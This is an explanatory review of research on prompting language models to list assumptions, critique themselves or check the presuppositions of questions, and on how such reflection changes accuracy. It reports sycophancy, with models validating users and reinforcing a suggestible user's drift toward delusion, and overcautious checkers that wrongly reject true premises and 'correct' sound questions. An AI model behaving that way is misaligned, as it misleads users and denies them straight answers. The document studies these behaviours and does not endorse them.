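# Does prompting language models to list their assumptions change their conclusions?

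## What would count as a listed assumption changing a conclusion?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask these models to reflect as well as answer, by listing their assumptions, criticising what they just wrote or arguing the other side. They would give a colleague the same advice, hoping that stating what a conclusion rests on will improve it. This is harder to test than it looks, because a model's answer can change after reflection for reasons unrelated to what the reflection contained.

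Suppose a user asks a model what time it will be in London when a two-hour flight that leaves Madrid at 9:00 lands there. If the model answers 11:00, it has assumed that the two cities keep the same time. London is an hour behind, so the right answer is 10:00. If the user asks again, telling the model to list its assumptions first, and it answers 10:00, the list may have produced the better answer, or the model may have given 10:00 on a second try anyway.

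### What the order of writing allows

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, lays out the cycle: the model processes the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one token, and the program appends it to the text before the next cycle begins. "The text so far" means the user's prompt plus everything the model has already written. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product with one factor per token:

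$$P(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n) = P(w_1) \cdot P(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

These models are autoregressive. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones and "is never revisited" (*Discrete Diffusion Models*, 2026).

A list of assumptions that comes before the answer is part of the input to every step that produces the answer, so it can affect the answer. A list that comes afterward can affect only a later revision, if the user asks for one. *BiasFilter* (2025) includes a prompt for each order. One is an instruction to explain any invalid assumptions in an article and then continue the article, so the explanation can shape the whole continuation. The other is an instruction to continue the article and then rewrite that continuation without biased assumptions, so considering assumptions can affect only the rewrite.

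The request to list assumptions comes before the answer even when the list comes after it. A prompt such as "answer, then list your assumptions" puts the idea of assumptions into the input before the model has written anything, so if the answer shifts under that prompt, the shift is due to the request rather than the list. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought (reasoning text) before the final answer, often out of the user's sight. With these models, even a list at the top of the visible reply may come after the model has already written its answer in the chain of thought.

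Listing assumptions before the conclusion doesn't guarantee that they influence it, so the order of writing can rule out an influence but can't establish one. Boman points out that later computation may ignore the earlier text. A model can also settle on an end point before writing the text that leads to it, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes for rhymes in poetry. A list of assumptions could likewise be post-hoc reasoning, meaning stated reasons that accompany an answer already settled by other means.

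Diffusion language models are an exception to the one-way rule. They start with a full-length draft of blanks and work on all the positions at once over several rounds, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains. Some versions can revise any position throughout the process. These models are still rare, and *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes virtually all production models as autoregressive.

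### Four ways to ask for reflection

Assumption elicitation means prompting a model to state what it is taking for granted, before or after it answers. A typical prompt is "Before you answer, list the assumptions you are making." *Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) defines an implicit assumption as a set of propositions that must all hold for the answer to follow logically from the question. For example, the answer 11:00 requires that Madrid and London keep the same time, but not that the flight is full.

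A presupposition is slightly different because it is a claim that the question itself takes for granted. "How fast do winged leopards fly?" presupposes that leopards have wings, regardless of the answer. Some prompts target presuppositions instead. One in *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) has the model extract "both explicit and implicit atomic assumptions" from the user's question, one per line.

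Self-critique is a model's written assessment of its own earlier answer. A critique does not by itself change the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that includes the line "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find."

In self-refinement, a model criticises and then rewrites its own output, in one or more rounds. A user might type "List what is wrong with your answer, rewrite it to fix those problems, and repeat until you find none." Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, define the loop formally. The same model writes a draft, then feedback on it, then a new draft from a prompt that contains the question and all earlier drafts and feedback. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. The written feedback is optional in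 principle. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call a rewrite with no explicit criticism before it "direct refinement". Comparing the two methods can help show what the criticism adds.

Huang and colleagues call self-correction *intrinsic* when the model revises with no outside feedback, tools or correct answers to consult. This restriction matters because a web search or a failed software test brings in new information, and any improvement that follows may be due entirely to that information rather than to reflection.

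A consider-the-opposite prompt instructs the model to give reasons why a judgment could be wrong, or to make the case for the contrary judgment. An example is "Give the best reasons your judgment could be mistaken, then state your final judgment." The idea comes from research on people. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in social judgment arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure they credit Francis Bacon with noticing first. Unlike an instruction to be fair and unbiased, which calls for an attitude, the prompt specifies what the model should write.

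Researchers sometimes call all of these techniques "metacognition". In psychology, the term covers monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that this usage often matches that meaning only loosely.

### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

"Listing assumptions changed the conclusion" could mean that the answer changed, that it improved, or that the content of the list caused the change, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

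To show that the answer changed, an experimenter needs a no-reflection baseline, meaning answers from the same model to the same questions, with the same settings but without the instruction to reflect. In self-refinement, the model's first draft can serve as the baseline. When the list comes before the answer, there is no first draft, so the baseline has to come from a separate run. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines the answer-change rate as the share of answers that differ before and after revision, whether or not they are correct. A model that moves from 11:00 to 12:00 on the flight question counts as having changed its answer. For questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to take a job, the answer-change rate may be the only thing anyone can measure.

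To show that the answer improved, the experimenter also needs to know the correct answers, and should use them only for scoring. Using them to decide when the model stops revising gives it information that no real user has. Kamoi and colleagues require the first answer to be the best the model can give with the information available to the revision step. If the critique prompt mentions that cities can lie in different time zones and the original prompt did not, a resulting correction should be credited to the hint. The score can also rise without a change in the conclusion, if the first answer is right but in a form the scoring program can't read and the second pass restates it in a readable form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes this as format repair masquerading as self-correction.

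The claim about content is the hardest to establish. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can yield 11:00 on one try and 10:00 on the next, even without a list. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, describes a related problem with models that read several candidate solutions before answering. The model might reach a correct answer by picking a correct candidate, combining useful steps from flawed ones, or solving the problem afresh, and accuracy alone cannot show which happened. Farmanfarmaian therefore has the same model solve the problem again, given only the problem, under the same settings and output limit. This is a second-sample control, which *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) calls "blind resampling". A stricter version matches the total number of tokens, since reflection uses extra ones. *Sample More, Reflect Less*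 (2026) argues that the practical question is whether self-criticism helps more than using the same number of tokens for further samples.

Even if a list beats a second sample, the benefit might come from having more text between question and answer, since each extra token gives the model another round of computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that rows of dots are enough to raise accuracy in some models. A test therefore needs a comparison with placebo text, which is filler or irrelevant text of matched length. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) included an early version of this comparison, in which the model wrote only dots, and also tested order by placing the reasoning after the answer.

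A placebo made of dots controls for computation but doesn't resemble a list. A list of true but useless assumptions ("the plane is airworthy", "the clock works") is a closer match, since it differs from the real list mainly in relevance. An off-topic passage may distract the model and make its answers worse, in which case the real list would look helpful only because it is less distracting. The experiment therefore needs the plain baseline as well as the placebo.

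The most direct test changes one assumption in the list, for example from "Madrid and London keep the same time" to "London is one hour behind Madrid", and lets the model continue to its answer with the rest of the list unchanged. If the answer moves from 11:00 to 10:00, the model is using that line. Boman proposes a fuller set of comparisons, in which the model answers directly, after its own reasoning, after inserted correct reasoning, after minimally corrupted reasoning, and after irrelevant text of the same length. Researchers have made similar edits to reasoning text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) documents that when the edited text states an answer outright, the model may simply follow it. A clean edit therefore changes the assumption without including "10:00" or "11:00".

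If editing a listed assumption changes the answer, the answer is sensitive to that assumption, but asking for the list may still have made no difference. The model might answer 11:00 both with no list and after writing down the same-time assumption. Finding out whether the request changed the answer requires a baseline answer given without a list.

A listed assumption can also make an answer wrong. For example, a model that lists "London is two hours behind Madrid" and uses it to answer 9:00 follows its list but gets the wrong answer. Accuracy can also rise even when the content of the list has no effect on the answer.

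### Counting fixes and breaks

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions, revises, and a scorer marks both rounds. Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times ($RR$), right then wrong ($RW$), wrong then right ($WR$), or wrong both times ($WW$). Accuracy is $(RR + RW)/N$ before the revision and $(RR + WR)/N$ after it. Subtract, and the questions that stayed right cancel:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{WR}{N} - \frac{RW}{N}$$

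The change in accuracy equals the share of all questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an exact accounting identity and involves no model of behaviour. It requires the same questions and scoring rule before and after.

Here is an invented case with 100 questions.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
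|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The revision corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 10 right answers wrong, so 22 answers change in correctness while accuracy rises by only 2 points. More answers may have changed, because some of the 28 that stayed wrong could have moved from one wrong answer to another. The totals alone, 60 correct before the revision and 62 after, don't show how many answers changed, because they would be the same with 2 corrections and no new errors as with 40 corrections and 38 new errors.

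There could also be 22 flips even if reflection had no effect. If a model had an independent 60% chance of being right on every question in every run, then between two runs without reflection about 24 answers in 100 would go from wrong to right (0.4 × 0.6) and about 24 from right to wrong, with no expected change in accuracy. Real models are usually steadier than this on any given question, since some questions are easy for them and others are too hard, but measuring how much steadier requires a second-sample control.

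The shares depend on how many answers were right to begin with, so it helps to convert them into rates. Let $p$ be the initial accuracy, $f$ the fix rate (the fraction of initially wrong answers that the revision corrects) and $b$ the break rate (the fraction of initially right answers that it spoils). The wrong-to-right share is then $(1-p)f$ and the right-to-wrong share is $pb$. Revision raises accuracy only if

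$$(1-p)f > pb, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad b < \frac{(1-p)f}{p}$$

In the invented case, $f$ is 12/40, or 30%, and $b$ is 10/60, or about 16.7%. With $p = 0.6$, the gain is 0.12 − 0.10, the same 2 points. A model with 90% initial accuracy and the same two rates would gain 3 points from fixes and lose 15 from breaks, a net loss of 12. With a 30% fix rate, its accuracy would improve only if its break rate were below about 3.3%.

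| Initial accuracy | Break rate must stay below (fix rate 30%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |

The more accurate a model already is, the lower its break rate must be to avoid a net loss in accuracy. Reitich notes that at 95% accuracy, correcting every error would add only 5 points, so a break rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy whatever the fix rate.

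This arithmetic gives a fix and a break equal weight, but *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) allows the weights to differ. If breaking a right answer does twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the ceiling on the break rate halves, to about 1.7% in the 90% case.

The identity also assumes that the model revises every answer. *The Calibration Floor* gives a version for selective revision, where the model revises only if its confidence in the first answer falls below some threshold. The fix term is then multiplied by the fraction of wrong answers that trigger a revision, and the break term by the fraction of right answers that do. Suppose low confidence flags 80% of the 90% model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the fix and break rates that produced the 12-point loss hold among the flagged answers, fixes add 2.4 points and breaks subtract 1.5,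 for a net gain of about 0.9.

Researchers have measured fix and break rates for many models. Reitich cautions against treating these rates as traits of the model alone, because they also depend on the prompt, question set and scoring rule. Rewording a critique prompt can change the break rate on the same questions.

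## What happens when models are told to list assumptions before answering?

Few experiments test this prompt directly. In the two that come closest to isolating its effect, listing assumptions did not reliably improve the answer. In a third, models listed their assumptions about the user, and their replies sometimes became more flattering. Much of the remaining evidence concerns ambiguous requests, where a model must either ask for clarification or assume something.

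### One extra step in an argument prompt

The older of the two experiments is by Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, who ran nine models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, on nine datasets that cover commonsense questions, logic, social bias and other tasks. They built on earlier methods in which a model writes out background knowledge or implicit facts before it answers. Each of their four prompts adds an instruction after the question:

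- Direct answer: give only the correct answer.
- Chain of thought: think about each option step by step.
- Argument: argue for and against each option, then choose the one with the strongest argument.
- Argument with assumptions: argue for and against each option, identify the implicit assumptions behind each argument, then choose the option with the strongest argument.

The two argument prompts differ by a single step, so comparing them is close to an ablation, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest alone. (The main text of the paper describes a different procedure, in which the model states what would have to hold for each option to be correct and ranks the options by how feasible that is. The prompts in the appendix ask for arguments in both versions.)

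The extra step could move scores a long way in either direction, as these results for Llama 3 70B show.

| Prompt | StrategyQA | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.77% | 41.91% |
| Chain of thought | 74.67% | 39.04% |
| Argument | 72.05% | 52.05% |
| Argument with assumptions | 45.41% | 73.44% |

StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that depend on unstated reasoning steps, and StereoSet measures stereotyping. Listing assumptions can help one model and hurt another on the same dataset. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 33.93% to 51.70% but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 68.93% to 56.91%.

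Across the eight models other than Aya 35B, the prompt that asked for assumptions scored lower than the plain argument prompt in 47 of 72 comparisons, higher in 24 and the same in one. The average loss was about three-quarters of a point. With the extra step, all eight models did worse on CommonSenseQA, mostly by about a point or less, while seven did better on AlpacaEval, a task based on human annotations. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy report that scores on the two prompts differ by 4.09 points on average, ignoring direction, the smallest gap between any two prompts. They conclude that models are generally resilient to this kind of variation, which seems too generous because the extra step moved some scores by more than 20 points.

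The experiment can't show what caused those swings. Each score comes from one run with the randomness turned off, so we don't know how much a trivial rewording of the prompt would have changed it. The assumption step also makes the model write more, and the experiment had no placebo text of similar length for comparison. The prompt still ends with an instruction to choose the strongest argument, and it doesn't instruct the model to use the assumptions it has just identified. Llama 3 70B's score of 45.41% is worse than chance on yes/no questions, so it's plausible that the model often failed to give a clear yes or no, rather than reasoning to the wrong one.

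There are also smaller reasons for caution. Most of the models were compressed 4-bit versions, and all of them are now old. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 1.5B have scores on the IBM-30K dataset that are identical to two decimals under all four prompts, which looks like a copying error.

### Listing the conditions a goal depends on

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most models recommended walking. The question looks ideal for assumption listing, since a model that writes down "the car must be at the car wash" has the fact it needs to answer correctly.

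*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) proposed a related fix, a prompt structure called STAR that makes the model state its goal before reasoning about how to achieve it. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the experimenters put STAR inside a longer production prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials in one condition and 6 of 20 in another. In the second condition, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The other four recommendations to drive came in replies that didn't mention this, so stating the relevant assumption and reaching the matching conclusion did not always go together.

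Even a perfect score on the car wash question is weak evidence, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out. A model that recommends driving to every destination would also get it right. They therefore pair each question with a version in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, walking is fine. Their measure, selectivity, is

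$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model picks the cautious action (driving) when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is how often it picks the same action when the condition has been removed. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 0, because it picks driving 100% of the time in both versions.

Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and human raters agreed that the edit in each pair reverses the right choice. Before collecting results, Li and colleagues registered a plan to test three prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to "list the necessary conditions that must be true" for the goal to be met, another gave a generic instruction to think step by step, and the third told the model to break the goal into steps or resources.

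| Model | Selectivity without an added prompt | Change when listing conditions | Change with generic chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.637 | −0.019 | +0.009 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | −0.044 | +0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | +0.027 | −0.013 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | −0.010 | +0.004 |

None of the changes from listing conditions remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only one of the twelve results did, a gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. The GPT-5.4 estimate is the most informative of the listing results, though it may be partly noise. Listing conditions barely changed its choices when the hidden condition applied (+0.004), but the model picked the cautious action more often when the condition was absent (+0.049). Asking a model for necessary conditions may encourage it to find some whether or not they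 matter.

The same prompt had seemed to work on HOB, the team's earlier, looser benchmark of 500 prompts. HOB's strict score counts a prompt as solved only if all ten of a model's sampled answers are right.

| Model | All prompts | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
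| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose, but the model got worse at the questions the prompt was supposed to help with. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, which a general shift toward caution can't explain. The strict score also rewards consistency, so a prompt that only made a model's answers more consistent would raise it. HOB's edited questions often change more than the hidden condition, and the grading model is given that condition. In a separate check, a grader with that information marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the condition had been removed. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement between the two benchmarks to any single difference. CORE-100 is the better-controlled test, but the HOB result for GPT-5.4 is some reason to think that listing conditions helps that model when it answers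 freely.

CORE-100's standard format puts the choice on the first line of the reply. If Li and colleagues kept that format with the listing prompt, the model wrote any visible list after its answer, so only conditions it had worked through in hidden reasoning could have affected that answer. They also tested only one wording of each prompt.

They did find that the content of an assumption can matter when someone else supplies it. To one version of each question they added a clause stating the hidden condition (a couch is "far too heavy to carry"), and to another they added an irrelevant clause of similar length (the couch has a light gray cover). Most tests of assumption listing lack this kind of placebo comparison. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. The relevant one raised the rate of right choices by 0.16 more than the placebo for Llama 4 Scout and by 0.12 more for GPT-OSS-120B.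 The gains were smaller for models that already rarely missed the condition.

GPT-OSS-120B therefore benefited from reading the right condition, but its selectivity didn't rise when it had to supply the conditions itself. The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. A model that overlooks a condition when answering may also tend to overlook it when listing assumptions, or it may list the condition and then ignore it, as some Sonnet 4.6 replies did.

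### Listing assumptions about the user

A model also makes assumptions about the person asking. Someone who writes "was I wrong to do this?" may want an honest verdict or comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models write down such assumptions before replying. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or candour.

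One study used two kinds of prompt. In response to the open-ended one, the model lists the "top three possible mental models" of the user, each with a description and a probability. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved-parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms. Across three datasets of personal advice and conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the lists.

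With the structured prompts, the model scores nine fixed dimensions from 0 to 1 and explains each score. Five come from research on the kinds of support people seek: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. Cheng and colleagues added four that they expected to be relevant to sycophancy: whether the user wants validation, whether the user is right, whether the user has more information about the situation than the model, and whether the user wants an objective view. In both approaches, the model writes its list and then its reply in a single output.

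Cheng and colleagues then rated the replies on three forms of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing of the problem. Replies written after a structured list were as sycophantic as ordinary replies or more so. Where the answer changed, then, it tended to change for the worse, at least for users who needed a frank verdict. (One of the datasets consists of posts by people who were in the wrong.)

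The scores in the lists also correlated with the replies. The higher a model scored the user's wish for emotional support, the more validating its reply was, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation between scoring the user as right and accepting the user's framing was 0.47. But these correlations don't show that the scores caused the sycophancy. A distressed message can produce a high score for emotional support, and it can produce a gentle reply whether or not the model writes a list. The structured prompt also mentions validation and being right, so the prompt itself could have shifted the replies, whatever scores the model gave. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scores, an experimenter could keep the prompt and swap in scores from a different conversation, or have the model rate something irrelevant, such as the user's spelling. Cheng and colleagues have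 further evidence from interventions on the models' internal activations, but it concerns the assumptions inside the model more than the written list.

Cheng and colleagues studied what happens when models read their own earlier lists, using simulated 20-turn conversations in which a suggestible user drifts toward delusion. The models' scores for emotional support, belonging and companionship rose as the conversations went on, and rose more steeply when the conversation history included all the earlier lists. Nobody had checked or corrected the lists in between, so rereading them seems to have reinforced what the models had already assumed.

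The assumptions a model lists may be systematically wrong. Cheng and colleagues wrote questions that implicitly ask for reassurance ("this outfit looks okay, right?") and showed them to two groups of people. One group, given no stated recipient, judged that the asker wanted reassurance or emotional support in 94% of cases. The other group imagined putting the same questions to an AI system and expected that kind of support in only 58%. The models gave the questions high scores for validation-seeking, as the first group did. A model that acts on this assumption will often comfort people who wanted information, and writing the assumption down does not correct it.

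### Ambiguous requests

When a request is ambiguous, only the user has the missing information, so a model can't recover it for certain by reflecting. Models often guess anyway. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) took factual questions and removed what each one was about. Five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed, less accurately than on the complete questions and without wording that would warn the user. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, coding agents' most common failure in single-turn use was to silently pick a likely reading and write the code. Stating the assumption isn't necessarily better, since *ClarEval* also counts it as a failure when an agent invents a constraint, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", and carries on instead of asking.

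The most favourable result for listing comes from *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 questions whose answers depend on an unstated condition. For example, the king of England in 1688 was James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. The models read retrieved Wikipedia passages, identified the conditions, and then gave an answer for each one. Performance improved by 20% over the standard approach of answering straight from the passages, and by a further 5% when the experimenters supplied the conditions.

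This shows that listing conditions can produce a more complete response when a question has several answers. It is weaker evidence on whether listing helps a model reach a single right answer, because the reference answers are organised by condition and the scoring takes conditions into account. *Chain of Condition* (2024) reports a similar pattern on questions whose answers hold only under certain conditions. Removing the step that identifies the conditions lowered accuracy much more when the scoring covered both answers and conditions than when it covered answers alone.

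Results are less encouraging for long research reports. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* The researchers removed details from research questions, such as the time period, the technical terms or the criteria the user cared about, and scored the reports against the original questions. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and went ahead instead of asking.

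In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed the gap in the question. But nobody told the agents to state assumptions, so this doesn't test the prompt. Agents probably notice a gap more often when it is serious, and a serious gap would hurt any report. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A fair test would give agents the same incomplete questions and, in a random half of the runs, tell them to state their assumptions.

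A long list of assumptions isn't much use if most of them make no difference to the answer. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, offer a way to measure which ones do. Their system finds the ambiguous phrases in a question, writes several possible clarifications of each, and has a model answer under every combination. The uncertainty that comes from the question's wording is

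$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[H(Y \mid x, c)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $C$ the clarification. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Suppose a model is asked "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" and gives the figure for Dubai half the time and for New York the other half. The entropy is 1 bit. If naming the city makes the model give the same answer every time, the entropy falls to 0, so the ambiguity of "the city" accounts for the whole bit. When a question has several ambiguous phrases, the method divides the total reduction in entropy among them by averaging how much each clarification adds to it across all combinations of the others. Lee and colleagues tested the method on detecting ambiguity, including in medical dialogues, but did not test whether listing the important assumptions leads to better answers.

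### Asking, and letting people correct the list

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between stating assumptions and asking about them comes from structural engineering. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an AI agent turns a written design brief into a specification for software that works out where to place material in a part, and it tags the items it has assumed. Letting the agent ask questions fixed all six of its remaining misreadings without making any correct results wrong, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

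The experimenters then allowed questions only about items the agent had tagged as assumed. This eliminated the needless questions but lost three correct outcomes, because the agent failed to ask about items it had tagged. A reader of the specification also could not reliably spot where the agent had made up an interpretation. In this small test, labelling assumptions did not work nearly as well as resolving them.

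When a model asks a question instead of listing its assumptions, the reply gives it new information. A user's correction to a listed assumption does too, so any improvement that follows may be due to the correction rather than the list. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes this kind of exchange. The agent can propose an interpretation of incomplete requirements, and a second model, which plays the client and has the complete requirements, confirms or corrects it. Gains in this setting reflect both the quality of the agent's question and the information in the answer.

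For users, being able to see and correct a model's assumptions may be the better reason to ask for a list. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) studied tools that show users the AI's assumptions about their data and let them edit those assumptions. Participants liked the control this gave them, and one said it spared them from "engineering your prompts". In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), users could comment on and edit a tree of the model's reasoning, and their ratings of how aware they were of its assumptions differed significantly from those for a standard interface. But some participants in the data-analysis study had to search for the step or column an assumption referred to, and two would have preferred to tell the AI in ordinary language what to change.

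## Does checking the assumptions inside a question improve the answer?

Users also make assumptions, and their questions sometimes contain false ones. A model that checks a question's assumptions before answering catches more of the false ones, but it also wrongly "corrects" many true ones. Most questions contain no false assumptions, so checking can do more harm than good overall. Checking works better when a question leaves out a fact than when it includes a false one.

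### The usual pipeline

Suppose a user asks "Why did the Titanic leave for New York from Liverpool?" The standard method has three steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the question's presuppositions. Here they are that the Titanic left for New York and that it left from Liverpool.
2. **Check.** A model labels each presupposition true or false, sometimes with the help of retrieved passages. The first is true. The second is false, because the ship left from Southampton.
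3. **Answer or correct.** If every presupposition passes, the model answers normally. If any fails, a note in the prompt names it and tells the model to correct it and respond on the corrected basis.

A mistake in the second step carries over to the third. Suppose a user asks why the ship left from Southampton, which it did, but the checker labels that presupposition false. The model then receives a note that the question contains an error, and the user gets a wrong correction instead of an answer. Each extra presupposition in a question adds another chance of this mistake.

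### Better on false premises, worse on sound ones

In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this pipeline on both kinds of question. They used four benchmarks:

- (QA)² contains real search-engine queries.
- CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
- Syn-QA2 pairs a sound question with a false one made by swapping an entity in a known fact.
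- Cancer-Myth contains patient-style questions that a model wrote from common cancer myths and physicians verified.

The researchers compared plain answering with two versions of the pipeline and a variant that first turns the question into a statement. Other methods used a single prompt, such as one telling the model to look for errors before responding or one asking it, yes or no, whether the question contains a false assumption. The remaining methods tuned the prompt automatically, retrained the model or switched off some of its internal components. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open-weight models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, and varied the amount of retrieved evidence.

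Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies from 1 to 5. On a question with a false presupposition, 1 means the reply ignored or reinforced the error, and 5 means the reply clearly corrected the error. On a sound question, 1 means the reply wrongly accused the user of an error, and 5 means the reply treated the question as normal.

In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on sound questions. The yes/no check was the most extreme case. On Cancer-Myth without retrieval, it raised the share of false-presupposition questions on which Gemini scored a 5 from 29% to 92%. But Gemini then gave the worst possible reply to 94% of the sound questions, all of which it had treated as normal with plain answering.

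The pipeline doesn't always improve answers much for the extra work it takes. On CREPE without retrieval, Gemini scored a 5 on 70% of false-presupposition questions both with and without the pipeline, but its share of 5s on sound questions fell from 100% to 93% with the pipeline.

### Why true presuppositions fail the check

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the second step, judging the presuppositions. They skipped extraction and gave the checkers presuppositions that were already written out, so any errors came from the judging step.

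| Gemini 3 Flash, no retrieval | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 93 of 100 | 38 of 116 |
| Cancer-Myth, with reasoning | 98 of 100 | 25 of 116 |
| Syn-QA2 | 277 of 300 | 222 of 300 |
| Syn-QA2, with reasoning | 277 of 300 | 215 of 300 |

Gemini rejected 93% of the false presuppositions, but it also rejected 67% of the true ones. A checker that rejected everything would get all 100 false presuppositions right, and reasoning moved Gemini closer to doing so on Cancer-Myth. A Llama model specialised for medicine did about as badly on the true presuppositions, accepting 36 of 116.

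Cancer-Myth may exaggerate the problem, because a presupposition can look false without its context. In one sound question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy. The written presupposition is that terminating the pregnancy "is recommended for breast cancer treatment", which a careful checker could reasonably reject as a general claim. The presuppositions in Syn-QA2 are simpler factual claims, but Gemini still rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

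Reasoning doesn't always make models more dismissive. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built queries from about 13,000 claims and compared models with reasoning on and with it off or set to a minimum. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded correctly to 82.8% of true claims, up from 70.4%, and to 73.2% of false ones, up from 71.6%. Qwen 3 8B, however, gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones. The models in this study were replying to users, whereas Gemini labelled isolated statements in the table, which may explain some of the difference. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false claims.

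Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same indiscriminate objections with a much simpler prompt, which told the model to point out any false assumption briefly instead of answering. On CREPE questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from explicitly contesting no false premises to contesting 74% of them, but it also contested 57% of sound questions, in one case stating that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B contested 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions. The prompt made both models object more often but did not make them much better at telling false premises from sound ones.

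Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and gave the checking instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect. Llama contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the instruction was given for a random 35%. The activations therefore contained some information about bad premises that the model didn't use well when told to check. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the probe was trained on labelled examples. The corrections were also unreliable. When Llama always received the instruction, an automatic comparison with reference answers could confirm a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions.

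Giving models more evidence has had mixed results. With four retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B accepted 133 of 300 true Syn-QA2 presuppositions, up from 68. Gemini accepted 203 with four passages, down from 222, but 229 with web search.

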